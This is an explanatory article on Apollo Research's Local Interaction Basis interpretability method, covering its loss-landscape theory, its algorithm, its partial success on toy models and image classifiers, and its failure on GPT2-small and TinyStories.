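# Apollo Research's Local Interaction Basis and the Report That It Failed on Language Models

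## What the Local Interaction Basis was meant to find

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a method for breaking the internal activity of a neural network into parts people can understand. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in May 2024 in two companion papers. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) sets out a theory of what makes networks hard to interpret. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests LIB, which is built on that theory. Lucius Bushnaq led the project and had worked on its conceptual framework before anyone else joined. Apollo Research announced both papers on 20 May in a forum post with the same title as the second. The method had some success on two small test networks but did not help on two language models, and Apollo Research called this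 "mostly a negative result" in the post.

### Neurons and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. In the simplest networks, each number is the output of one neuron. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use these activations and the network's weights to work out what computation the network performs.

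Single neurons are the obvious units for a wiring diagram of a model, but many of them respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A wiring diagram drawn in polysemantic neurons is close to useless, because every label in it means several things at once. Other neurons are easy to label. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one whose output is large whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. When a researcher turns it up or down, the model moves towards or away from blue-related concepts.

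So researchers look for features instead. A feature here is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. It is supposed to stand for one thing the network represents or uses. There is fair evidence that many features take this form. It is still unclear how these directions relate to the neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw two main possibilities.

One is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored this way interfere with each other a little. Superposition works if only a few features are active on any given input because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, most of the potential collisions then never happen. A set of directions with more members than the layer has dimensions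 is called overcomplete, and any one neuron will overlap with several of them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built toy networks that visibly use superposition. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), this settles that it occurs in at least some situations, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

The other, more mundane possibility is that the features form an ordinary basis, with no more directions than dimensions, that doesn't line up with the neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might store the brightness and redness of an image, with one neuron outputting their sum and the other their difference. Both neurons would respond to both quantities and look polysemantic, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each quantity its own axis. If the layer stored three features in its two dimensions, no rotation could separate them.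 *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists this kind of rotation among the ways polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. A researcher who finds polysemantic neurons therefore can't tell from that alone which situation the network is in, and Bushnaq and colleagues added that a network might combine the two, with superposition in some parts of a layer and not in others.

### The bet against superposition

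By the spring of 2024, methods based on superposition had produced better results. The main one was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large overcomplete set. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that SAEs gave the most human-interpretable results of any method at the time, but they still chose to test the ordinary basis.

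In the paper, Apollo Research objects to superposition because it is more complex. In the forum post, the team gave two reasons for leaving it out: they wanted to begin with the simplest possible version of the theory, and they wanted a bet that was "decorrelated with other research in the field". These are decent reasons for choosing how to spend research time, but they aren't evidence that language models store their features in an ordinary basis. If superposition had turned out to be wrong, a field that had put everything into SAEs would have had little to fall back on. An ordinary basis would also be much easier to find, since it requires only linear algebra, without training a dictionary or deciding how large it should be. But the experiments would test the theory and the bet on an ordinary basis together, so a failure could be due to either.

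### Parameters that do no work

Even if the features do form an ordinary basis, there are infinitely many ways to choose one. The standard choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA ranks a direction highly if the activations vary a lot along it, even if that variation has no influence on any later layer.

The Apollo team wanted a principle that took use into account, and looked for it in the loss landscape, which is the network's error, or loss, as a function of its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, so the team reasoned that the landscape must determine which features a network learns. On this account, a problem is that much of what a researcher finds in a trained network has no bearing on the loss. Networks are degenerate, meaning that one can change their parameters in many ways without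 changing what they compute.

Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, show how a language model can have different weights but behave the same way. A head multiplies what it reads by a value matrix $W_V$ and then by an output matrix $W_O$, and only the product $W_O W_V$ affects anything downstream. Doubling every number in $W_V$ and halving every number in $W_O$ therefore leaves the model's behavior unchanged, as does inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two. In the small transformer that the team later used as a test case, each head has width 32, which gives $32^2 = 1{,}024$ directions in which its parameters can change without affecting the model's behavior. Part of what someone finds by studying $W_V$ alone is therefore an accident of training. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) raises the same problem for methods that rely on the size of individual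 weights or gradients.

Everyone in the field knows about $W_O W_V$ and works around it. Bushnaq and colleagues expected trained networks to contain further degeneracy that nobody had catalogued, and their grounds for this came from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning due to Sumio Watanabe. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures how much freedom the parameters have. Take all the parameter settings whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and call the volume they fill $V(\epsilon)$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, or more exactly

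$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\; \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

If moving a parameter raises the loss quadratically, the range of values it may take has a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the parameter adds ½ to $\lambda$. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If $N_{\text{free}}$ of a network's $N$ parameters have no effect and the rest are quadratic, $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}(N - N_{\text{free}})$. Twice the learning coefficient is then the number of parameters that affect the loss, which the theory paper calls the effective parameter count.

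*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a two-parameter example. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a strip whose area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is ½ and the effective parameter count is one. The count need not be a whole number. If the loss rises as the fourth power of a parameter, that parameter adds ¼ to $\lambda$ and counts as half a parameter.

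Singular learning theory predicts that networks tend towards solutions with a low learning coefficient, and that these solutions generalise better. A well-trained network should therefore have more idle parameters than its architecture alone guarantees.

The textbook definition does not suit real networks, though, and Bushnaq and colleagues altered it in two places. Ordinary loss treats two parameter settings as equivalent if they do equally well on average, even if they make different mistakes. The authors replaced it with a "behavioral loss", the average squared distance between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original:

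$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2.$$

This is zero only where the two networks agree on every training input. It also puts the trained network at an exact minimum, even if training was incomplete. The other change was to stop $\epsilon$ at some small value instead of letting it go to zero, because the noise that training leaves in a network doesn't need to be explained. The parameter count can then depend on the value chosen. For example, with a loss of $c^2w^2 + w^4$ and a tiny $c$, the parameter $w$ counts as half a parameter at larger $\epsilon$ and as a whole one at smaller $\epsilon$. The paper left the choice of $\epsilon$ as an open problem.

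### Three sources of degeneracy

A weight connects a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next. A small change in the weight affects the network's output in proportion to the product of the first neuron's activation and the gradient at the second neuron, which is how strongly the output depends on that neuron's input. Redundancy in either the activations or the gradients produces redundant weights, which is where the freedom comes from.

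Linearly dependent activations are the simplest case. Suppose that on every training input the output of neuron 3 equals the sum of the outputs of neurons 1 and 2. Lowering a next-layer neuron's weight on neuron 3 and raising its weights on neurons 1 and 2 by the same amount then leaves its output on those inputs unchanged. Each such dependence frees one parameter for every neuron in the next layer, or 60 if that layer has 60 neurons.

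When the gradients are linearly dependent, some combination of the next layer's inputs has no effect on the output, so the weights that feed this combination are also free to change. This argument is a little weaker than the one for activations because it holds only for small changes. Larger changes can still raise the loss through higher-order terms.

The remaining source is specific to neurons that use the ReLU function, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, they either both pass their values through or both output zero, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, much as with $W_V$ and $W_O$. A block of $k$ such neurons can have up to $k^2$ free directions.

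Bushnaq and colleagues did not expect this list to be complete, and LIB addresses only part of it. LIB removes the freedom due to dependent activations and dependent gradients, but not the freedom due to synchronised ReLUs. The experimental paper therefore includes the assumption that linear dependence, in the activations of a layer and in the gradients between adjacent layers, is the main source of freedom in a network.

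### From idle parameters to sparse interactions

Clearing all this away was meant to produce a simpler interaction graph, in which nodes are features and edges measure how strongly a feature affects features in the next layer. A person might be able to follow a graph with few strong edges.

The theory paper by Bushnaq and colleagues proves a result in this direction for plain feedforward ReLU networks. It shows how to choose a representation in which each drop in the effective parameter count caused by dependent activations or synchronised neurons comes with at least one pair of nodes in adjacent layers that do not interact. The proof matches LIB poorly, because it covers synchronised neurons, which LIB ignores, but not the dependent gradients that LIB relies on. Both cover dependent activations, but there the proof gets its missing edges by disconnecting redundant neurons, which does not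 simplify the interactions that remain. The construction is also awkward to extend to the approximate dependencies found in real networks, so the paper proposes a different basis for practical use.

They argued separately that degeneracy favours modular networks. If two parts of a network do not interact, the free directions in one stay free whatever happens in the other, so the two sets add up. If the parts do interact, moving along one free direction can stop another from being free. In the extreme case of a loss equal to $w_1^2w_2^2$, each parameter is free while the other stays at zero, but they are not free together, so the effective parameter count is one instead of zero. All else equal, training should therefore favour separate modules. But they added that all else may not be equal, and that they could not confidently conclude that more modular networks have lower effective parameter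 counts overall.

The practical proposal is the Interaction Basis, of which LIB is a variant. It rotates and rescales the activations of each layer so as to discard directions that never vary or that have no effect on the output. Deriving it takes the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters, and the exact Hessian of a real network is unmanageable. Two independence assumptions bring it down to size. Write $f$ for activations and $g$ for gradients. For a network with a single output, the assumption within a layer is that

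$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'}\,g_i g_{i'} \;\approx\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_x g_i g_{i'}\Big),$$

so that one can average activations and gradients over the data separately. The assumption across layers is that each free direction belongs largely to one layer, which lets one treat the layers one at a time. James Martens and Roger Grosse had examined both in small networks and used them to good effect in optimisation. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless call them "strong assumptions", and it is easy to see why. The gradient at a ReLU neuron is zero on every input where the neuron is off, and the incoming activations decide when that is, so the two quantities are tied together by construction.

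Separate averages over the dataset also hide how a direction's importance depends on the input. A direction that matters on one input in ten thousand does not count as idle, even though it is idle on almost every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) later addressed this by searching for directions in parameter space that can be removed on some inputs but not on others. The theory paper suggests that dropping the independence assumptions might require an overcomplete basis, which would reintroduce superposition.

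The Local Interaction Basis also rests on the assumption that the shape of the loss landscape is informative about the mechanisms inside a network. In 2024 there was little direct evidence for this in language models. Ji and colleagues made the first comparison of the two in November 2026, on a circuit for matching brackets in the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Across 154 training checkpoints, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the component mattered to the output. Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the result lends the assumption only modest support.

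Bushnaq and colleagues conjectured that a real network would probably be more interpretable when rewritten in the Interaction Basis, and they expected a representation free of degeneracy to have sparser interactions as well. The experimental paper tested these ideas with PCA as the baseline. To succeed, LIB had to find features that were easier to interpret than principal components and interacted much more sparsely.

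## How the method works and how it did on small models

LIB gives each layer of a trained network a new set of axes in two steps. The whitening step uses only how the layer's activations vary. The Jacobian step uses how they affect the next layer, which it measures with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each direction in one layer changes each direction in the next. Both steps are linear, so the weights can absorb the change of axes and the network's outputs stay the same, except for the effect of anything LIB discards.

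The Jacobian step needs the features of the next layer, so the calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards. The last layer has no next layer, so its features are the principal components of the outputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues first had to rewrite each network as a single chain of layers. They folded the biases, the constants a layer adds to its inputs, into the weights by giving every layer an extra activation that always equals 1. Transformers also have a residual stream, a running total that each block reads from and adds to. The researchers made every layer pass this total along so that no information could bypass the layer under study.

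### From activations to features

Write $\mathbf{f}^l(x)$ for the activation vector of layer $l$ on input $x$, and $n$ for the number of inputs. The whitening step subtracts the mean, using a matrix $H^l$, and then carries out PCA by diagonalising

$$G^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big(H^l\mathbf{f}^l(x)\big)\big(H^l\mathbf{f}^l(x)\big)^T = U^{lT} D^l U^l.$$

The rows of $U^l$ are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix $D^l$ holds the variance along each. LIB drops directions with practically zero variance and divides the activations along each remaining direction by their standard deviation. The whitened activations $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}^l$ then have variance 1 in every direction, so the next step can use any rotation without bringing correlations back.

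The Jacobian step collects, for every input, the derivatives of the next layer's finished features $\hat{\mathbf{f}}^{l+1}$ with respect to the whitened activations:

$$J^l_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f^{\,l+1}_i}{\partial \tilde f^{\,l}_j}, \qquad M^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J^l(x)^T J^l(x) = V^{lT}\Lambda^l V^l.$$

The rows of $V^l$ are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. They are perpendicular directions in layer $l$, and the entries of the diagonal matrix $\Lambda^l$ measure how strongly each one affects the next layer. LIB rotates to these directions, drops those with no effect and multiplies the rest by the square roots of their entries in $\Lambda^l$, so that important features come out large. The whole transformation is $\hat{\mathbf{f}}^l = C^l\mathbf{f}^l$, with

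$$C^l = (\Lambda^l)^{1/2}\, V^l\, \big((D^l)^{1/2}\big)^{+}\, U^l\, H^l.$$

From right to left, $H^l$ centres the activations, $U^l$ rotates them to their principal components, $((D^l)^{1/2})^{+}$ whitens them, $V^l$ rotates them to the singular vectors and $(\Lambda^l)^{1/2}$ scales them by importance. The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero entries and leaves the zeros unchanged. In the last layer, $C^l$ is just $U^l H^l$, without rescaling.

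A made-up example shows the difference from PCA. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with mean zero, $a_1$ with variance 9 and $a_2$ with variance 1, and the next layer computes $y = 2a_2$. PCA ranks $a_1$ first because it has 90% of the variance, although the next layer doesn't use it. LIB whitens the activations by dividing $a_1$ by 3 and leaving $a_2$ unchanged. The Jacobian of $y$ with respect to the whitened activations is $(0, 2)$ on every input, so LIB drops the first direction and keeps one feature, $2a_2$, which equals $y$.

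Suppose another network stores $a_2$ at ten times the size and reads it with a weight of 0.2 instead of 2. The two networks behave identically, but $a_2$ now has variance 100, so PCA ranks it first. LIB's whitening step undoes the rescaling, so the Jacobian is again $(0, 2)$ and the feature is the same as before. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues showed that for the Interaction Basis, LIB's predecessor, any invertible linear change to a layer leaves the features the same up to sign, unless two of them are exactly equal in importance. The $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices of an attention head can also be changed in this way without changing the head's output, and PCA is sensitive to such changes.

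In the example, the layer's one feature feeds exactly one feature in the next layer. The theory paper proves that this always happens when the step from layer to layer is linear. Real layers are nonlinear, so the Jacobian changes from input to input, but the method must use a single rotation for all inputs. For one input, the singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions. For a whole dataset, the theory paper calls them "a guess of the best basis", with no proof that they give the sparsest interactions. This gap matters because sparse interactions were half the purpose of the method.

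The theory paper proposed taking derivatives of the network's final output instead of the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this global version and found little difference. On one modular addition network, described below, the global version needed 131 edges across the attention layer and the local version needed 133. Both needed 82 across the next block. They kept the local version because it takes less compute.

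The amount of computation matters most in transformers, where a feature at one position in the text can influence features at later positions, so the number of derivatives grows with the square of the text's length. The researchers avoided most of this work by giving the next layer's features a random plus or minus sign at each position, adding them up across positions, and differentiating the sum. The unwanted cross terms cancel on average, and one random draw of signs per input was enough.

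### Measuring interactions

Once every layer has its features, the next step is to measure the edges of the interaction graph. Measuring them by setting a feature to zero and seeing what changes can count the same effect twice. For example, if a feature equals the product $z_1z_2$, with $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 3$, setting either input to zero removes the full value of 6, so the two effects add up to 12.

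LIB uses integrated gradients instead. One scales all the activations of a layer up from zero to their actual values along a straight line, averages the derivative on the way and multiplies it by the activation:

$$A_{ij}(x) = \hat f^{\,l}_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\mathbf{z}=\alpha\hat{\mathbf{f}}^l(x)} d\alpha .$$

Here $F_i$ is the function that computes feature $i$ of the next layer. In the product example, each input contributes 3, for a total of 6. The contributions add up to the value they explain, a property called completeness.

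The team defended its choice in a separate forum post, *Interpretability*. Completeness is one of four standard requirements for dividing up credit in this way, and many methods meet all four. The team added a fifth: if someone rotates the axes so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should receive all the credit. The team sketched a proof that only the straight-line path meets all five, but had no principled way to decide whether the line should start at zero or at the average activation. One commenter rejected completeness as a requirement, and the reply defended it without much confidence.

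These values apply to one input at a time. For the interaction graph, LIB takes their root mean square over the dataset,

$$E_{ij} = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

because in a plain average positive and negative contributions would cancel. The averaged edges no longer satisfy completeness, but Apollo Research had not found a case where an important interaction got a negligible edge in a good basis. The choice of formulas was still somewhat provisional when the team released its code. The library, *rib (LIB)*, contains four versions of the basis and two of the edges, and its documentation describes the combination used in the paper as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

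Bushnaq and colleagues used edge ablation to compare how sparse two graphs are. Cutting the edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$ means setting $j$ to zero while computing $i$, but leaving $j$ at its normal value for every other feature. They removed as many edges as possible, smallest first, while keeping the network's performance above a threshold. The fewer edges a basis needs, the sparser its interactions. The test depends on edge size being a good guide to importance. If a small edge matters, the procedure cuts it early and the graph looks denser than it is. Cutting edges can also put the network into states that never arise in normal use, but they accepted this risk because the technique is common and seems to work.

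They also searched the graph for modules, groups of features that interact mostly with each other. For this they used the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, introduced to repair a fault in an older and very popular method, Louvain, whose groups can be badly connected or even fall into separate pieces. The algorithm assigns each node to a module so as to maximise

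$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_{ij} - \frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i, c_j),$$

summed over all pairs of adjacent layers. Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of an edge, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges at node $i$, $m$ is the total weight in the graph, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes share a module and 0 otherwise. The score is high when modules contain more edge weight than chance would put there.

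The weights are logarithms, $w_{ij} = \log(E_{ij}/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest edge the network needs to keep its accuracy. An edge a hundred times that size therefore counts as much as two edges ten times that size. This rule comes from the theory paper, where Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how much a connection between two modules reduces the freedom of their parameters and found that the reduction grows roughly with the logarithm of the connection's strength. Ideally they would have counted the nodes that must be removed to separate two modules, but this required too much computation, and they presented the module search as a proof of concept.

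### Modular addition

The first test used modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. With a modulus of 113, adding 100 and 20 gives 7. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers on this task, identical except for the random seed that set their starting weights. Each network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to answer all of them correctly, including those not used in training.

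Researchers already know a good deal about how networks do this, which makes it a convenient test. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard account. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so that wrapping around happens automatically. It uses several circles at once, each turning at a different frequency. The score for a candidate answer $c$, in the formula given by *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), is then a sum over frequencies $k$,

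$$\sum_k \cos\!\big(2\pi k(x+y-c)/113\big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, because every cosine then equals 1.

Researchers dispute the details. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that networks first add the two points on the circle as vectors, without adding their angles, even in a published network that earlier work had classed as a "clock". But the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored as clocks on an earlier measure meant to distinguish the two mechanisms. On either account the network uses a few separate frequencies, which is all the LIB test requires.

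A good feature should therefore mostly carry one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split each feature into waves, and called the feature monosemantic to the extent that a single wave explained its variance. They also looked for irrelevant features, which have visible edges coming in from the previous layer but none going out. For each network, the table gives a monosemanticity count for the ten highest-ranked features in each layer and a count of irrelevant features among the first 25 in the middle layer, between attention and the MLP (the block of ordinary neurons).

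| Seed | Over 90% one wave: LIB | Over 90% one wave: PCA | Apparently irrelevant: LIB | Apparently irrelevant: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant features. The authors counted 3 irrelevant features in the LIB basis and 14 in the PCA basis, although their itemized list of the PCA features, which the table follows, has 15. They counted by eye from the graphs and called the measure rough. Still, LIB had fewer in all five networks, which is what the Jacobian step should produce, and PCA has no simple way to fix this. The gap was wider in the last layer before the output, where PCA kept many irrelevant features and LIB kept none. That result is less impressive because only a linear projection follows that layer, and running PCA after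 the projection would remove most of the problem.

However, LIB's features were no more monosemantic than PCA's. LIB had 74 monosemantic features in total against 68 for PCA, but that lead comes entirely from seed 4. In the other four networks, PCA is slightly ahead, by 63 to 61. The authors also concluded that LIB features "are not clearly more monosemantic". In these networks, LIB reliably helped only with leaving out unused directions, not with separating the used ones.

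The results for sparsity were also mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two, which is no evidence of an advantage in such a small sample.

The module search worked well on one network, which the authors had picked as their simplest. Its modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. To get this result, the authors had to lower the setting that controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph from its default of 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the authors concluded that the search was not reliable. The task has a known answer that divides naturally by frequency, so a search that was unreliable here was unlikely to work well on networks whose structure nobody knows.

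### Animals and vehicles

The other test used image classifiers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were weak, classifying between 46.6% and 48.4% of test images correctly. Logistic regression on the raw pixels gets 41%, and an early convolutional network, a design better suited to images, got 87%. Bushnaq and colleagues expected their networks to rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness.

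Here LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of every network. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Two layers of 60 features have 3,600 possible edges between them, so a person could read a graph this sparse.

One path of thick edges ran through the whole graph, from the pixels to the output. When the authors inspected the features along it, they found that all of them helped to tell animals from vehicles. To measure how well, they used the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The single LIB direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, almost as good as the whole network's 0.946. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions. (The paper counts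 five classes of each kind, but the class list published by Krizhevsky, who created the dataset, has six animals and four vehicles.)

The direction separates animals from vehicles with an AUROC of 0.932, but it might also encode other information. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along it. The rest could be noise, or it could be information the network uses for something else. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction's activation on each image with the average for the image's true group, animal or vehicle. Accuracy on the full ten-class task rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

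Correcting the value along this direction corrects the network's answers, which is good evidence that later layers use the direction to separate animals from vehicles. It is weaker evidence that the direction does nothing else, because the intervention gives the network part of the right answer, and that benefit could outweigh the loss of other useful information stored there.

The task may also have suited LIB unusually well. LIB starts from the principal components of the outputs and traces their causes backwards. The network is much better at separating animals from vehicles than at naming the exact class, so that distinction is probably one of the main ways its outputs vary, and LIB would have started from it. PCA treats each layer separately and lacks this starting point. Even so, the animal-or-vehicle direction is the paper's clearest success. LIB isolated a feature that a person can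 name and followed it through every layer, and changing the feature had the predicted effect.

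## What happened on language models, and why

Bushnaq and colleagues then tried LIB on two existing language models and found that its features were no easier to interpret than principal components in either one. GPT2-small has 85 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. TinyStories-1M, which writes simple children's stories, has 1 million parameters, 8 layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide.

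### Position and little else

The first four LIB directions in GPT2-small track the position of a token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and position explains about 97% of their variance. The first direction separates the first token from the rest, the second increases steadily with position, and the third and fourth rise and fall in waves. PCA finds almost the same four directions, so the Jacobian step added nothing here.

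The team could not reliably interpret the other directions. For each one, they looked at the texts with the highest and lowest activations and at samples from four bands in between. In feature 109 of the sixth block, for example, most of the top examples were the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and others were surnames beginning with H. The bottom examples were mostly "cos" and similar tokens. The top examples alone might suggest a feature for names beginning with H, but no such label explained the texts in the middle. Bushnaq and colleagues worried that the top and bottom examples came from a few outliers in the data.

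Feature 105 was somewhat easier to interpret. It responded most to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but many examples with weaker responses didn't fit this pattern. Of three further directions picked at random, two had no clear meaning. The third responded at its negative end to words about watching, but that interpretation didn't hold elsewhere along the direction.

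The interaction graph was no easier to read, even though the researchers had simplified it. Layer normalisation rescales the activations by their overall spread, which connects every feature to every other one. The researchers gave the spread its own node to keep these connections out of the graph. The parts they could then interpret again concerned position. The opening-token feature strongly affected the spread, because the opening token has an unusually long activation vector in GPT2. The first two positional features fed into most of the attention outputs. The remaining edges across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret by hand, and the search for modules found none.

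In the edge ablation tests, LIB did slightly better than PCA, though the results were noisy. It needed fewer edges in some early attention layers and most MLP layers. In both bases, the team could remove 80 to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1. Even with 95% of its edges removed, a layer with 768 features on each side keeps nearly 30,000 of about 590,000 possible edges, while the image classifiers had needed about 25.

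LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, where it gave sparser interactions than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. The team still found the features no more interpretable, although all the paper's examples come from GPT2-small.

### How far the test goes

LIB used less data for GPT2-small than for TinyStories-1M, even though GPT2-small is the larger model. The Jacobian step used 500 sequences of text for GPT2-small and 50,000 for TinyStories-1M. The GPT2-small sequences were longer, so the difference in tokens was about twentyfold (512,000 against 10 million). GPT2-small also has twelve times as many directions to sort out. LIB's better result on TinyStories-1M could therefore come from the model or from the data, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which.

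Apollo chose not to test whether more data would improve LIB's result on GPT2-small. The Jacobians had taken about 24 GPU-hours, so matching the 10 million tokens would have taken roughly 480, but Apollo gave a different reason for stopping. Even if more data had raised the share of removable edges from about 80% to 90%, it wrote, LIB would very likely not have made a new kind of interpretability work possible on GPT2-small. This is a sound reason to stop the project, since halving the remaining 118,000 edges would still leave 59,000, but it leaves open whether LIB beats PCA on GPT2-small when both have enough data. It also covers only sparsity, though the TinyStories result suggests that more data would not have made the features readable either.

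The loss threshold was arbitrary, as the team said. A loss increase of 0.1 lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 10% on average, which is a noticeable drop in quality. The threshold is useful for ranking two bases, but it doesn't show that the removed edges were unimportant.

PCA was also the only baseline the team measured. Their view that SAE features were easier to interpret was only an impression. They judged interpretability by looking at examples, without a score or a blind comparison, so they could have missed a small difference between LIB and PCA. They would probably have noticed a difference as large as the one they hoped for.

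### The superposition diagnosis

Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that LIB failed on language models because these models use superposition, which an ordinary basis can't represent. For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features in them, as arrows $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. Exactly one feature is active on each input, and each is active a third of the time. The next layer reads each feature with its own ReLU neuron, $y_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_k \cdot f)$. When feature 1 is active, the first neuron receives 1 and the other two receive −½, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network therefore distinguishes the three features perfectly using only two dimensions.

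LIB starts with the covariance of the activations. Their mean is zero, so

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} u_k u_k^T = \frac{1}{2} I .$$

The variance is the same in every direction, and PCA has no preferred axes. Whitening multiplies all activations by $\sqrt{2}$. On an input where feature $k$ is active, only neuron $k$ responds, so the Jacobian has a single non-zero row, $u_k^T/\sqrt{2}$. Averaging over the inputs gives

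$$M = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{1}{2}\, u_k u_k^T = \frac{1}{4} I .$$

The Jacobian step has no preferred axes either. LIB can return only two directions, and which two it returns depends on arbitrary details of the numerical routine. More data would not help, because these averages are already exact.

Suppose the routine picks the horizontal and vertical axes, with $u_1$ horizontal. The vertical coordinate is then 0.87 for feature 2, −0.87 for feature 3 and 0 for feature 1. Ranking examples by this coordinate would put one concept at the top, an unrelated one at the bottom and a third in the middle, much as with "Hawk" and "cos". The interactions are also denser, with five edges from the two axes to the three neurons, compared with three edges from the true features. The similarity to feature 109 is only suggestive, though, because a badly chosen rotation of an ordinary basis would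 also mix unrelated features.

The paper did not test this diagnosis, and its conclusion introduces it with "We speculate". Running LIB on a toy network with known superposition would have added little evidence, since the example above already shows that LIB must fail there. A better test would be to apply a version of LIB that allows overcomplete bases to the same language models. The team named this as future work. Until someone does this, other assumptions behind LIB could still explain the failure, especially the use of one average over the whole dataset to decide which directions matter.

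A commenter on the announcement proposed saturated softmaxes as another cause. Attention uses a softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. If one of two scores is 10 higher than the other, its weight is 0.99995, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.00005. LIB would treat the score as nearly irrelevant, although a large enough change in it would redirect the attention completely.

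Bushnaq doubted that this explained the failure. The team had also evaluated gradients along a whole path from a baseline to the actual activations, which should pick up large changes, and the results were similar. He added that two nodes connected only through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, though that bit may be important. He still thought superposition was the most likely cause. His reply is reasonable evidence against the softmax explanation, but he gave no figures comparing the results.

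### From activations to parameters

In January 2025, four researchers who had worked on LIB joined Lee Sharkey, also at Apollo Research, in publishing attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method abandons the search for a basis of activations and instead writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components. These are trained to meet three conditions: they must add up to the original weights, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

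Like LIB, the method looks for idle directions, but they need to be idle only on some inputs, which removes the limit on the number of features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that standard matrix factorisations can't find more components than the matrix's rank, the same limit that makes LIB fail in the three-feature example.

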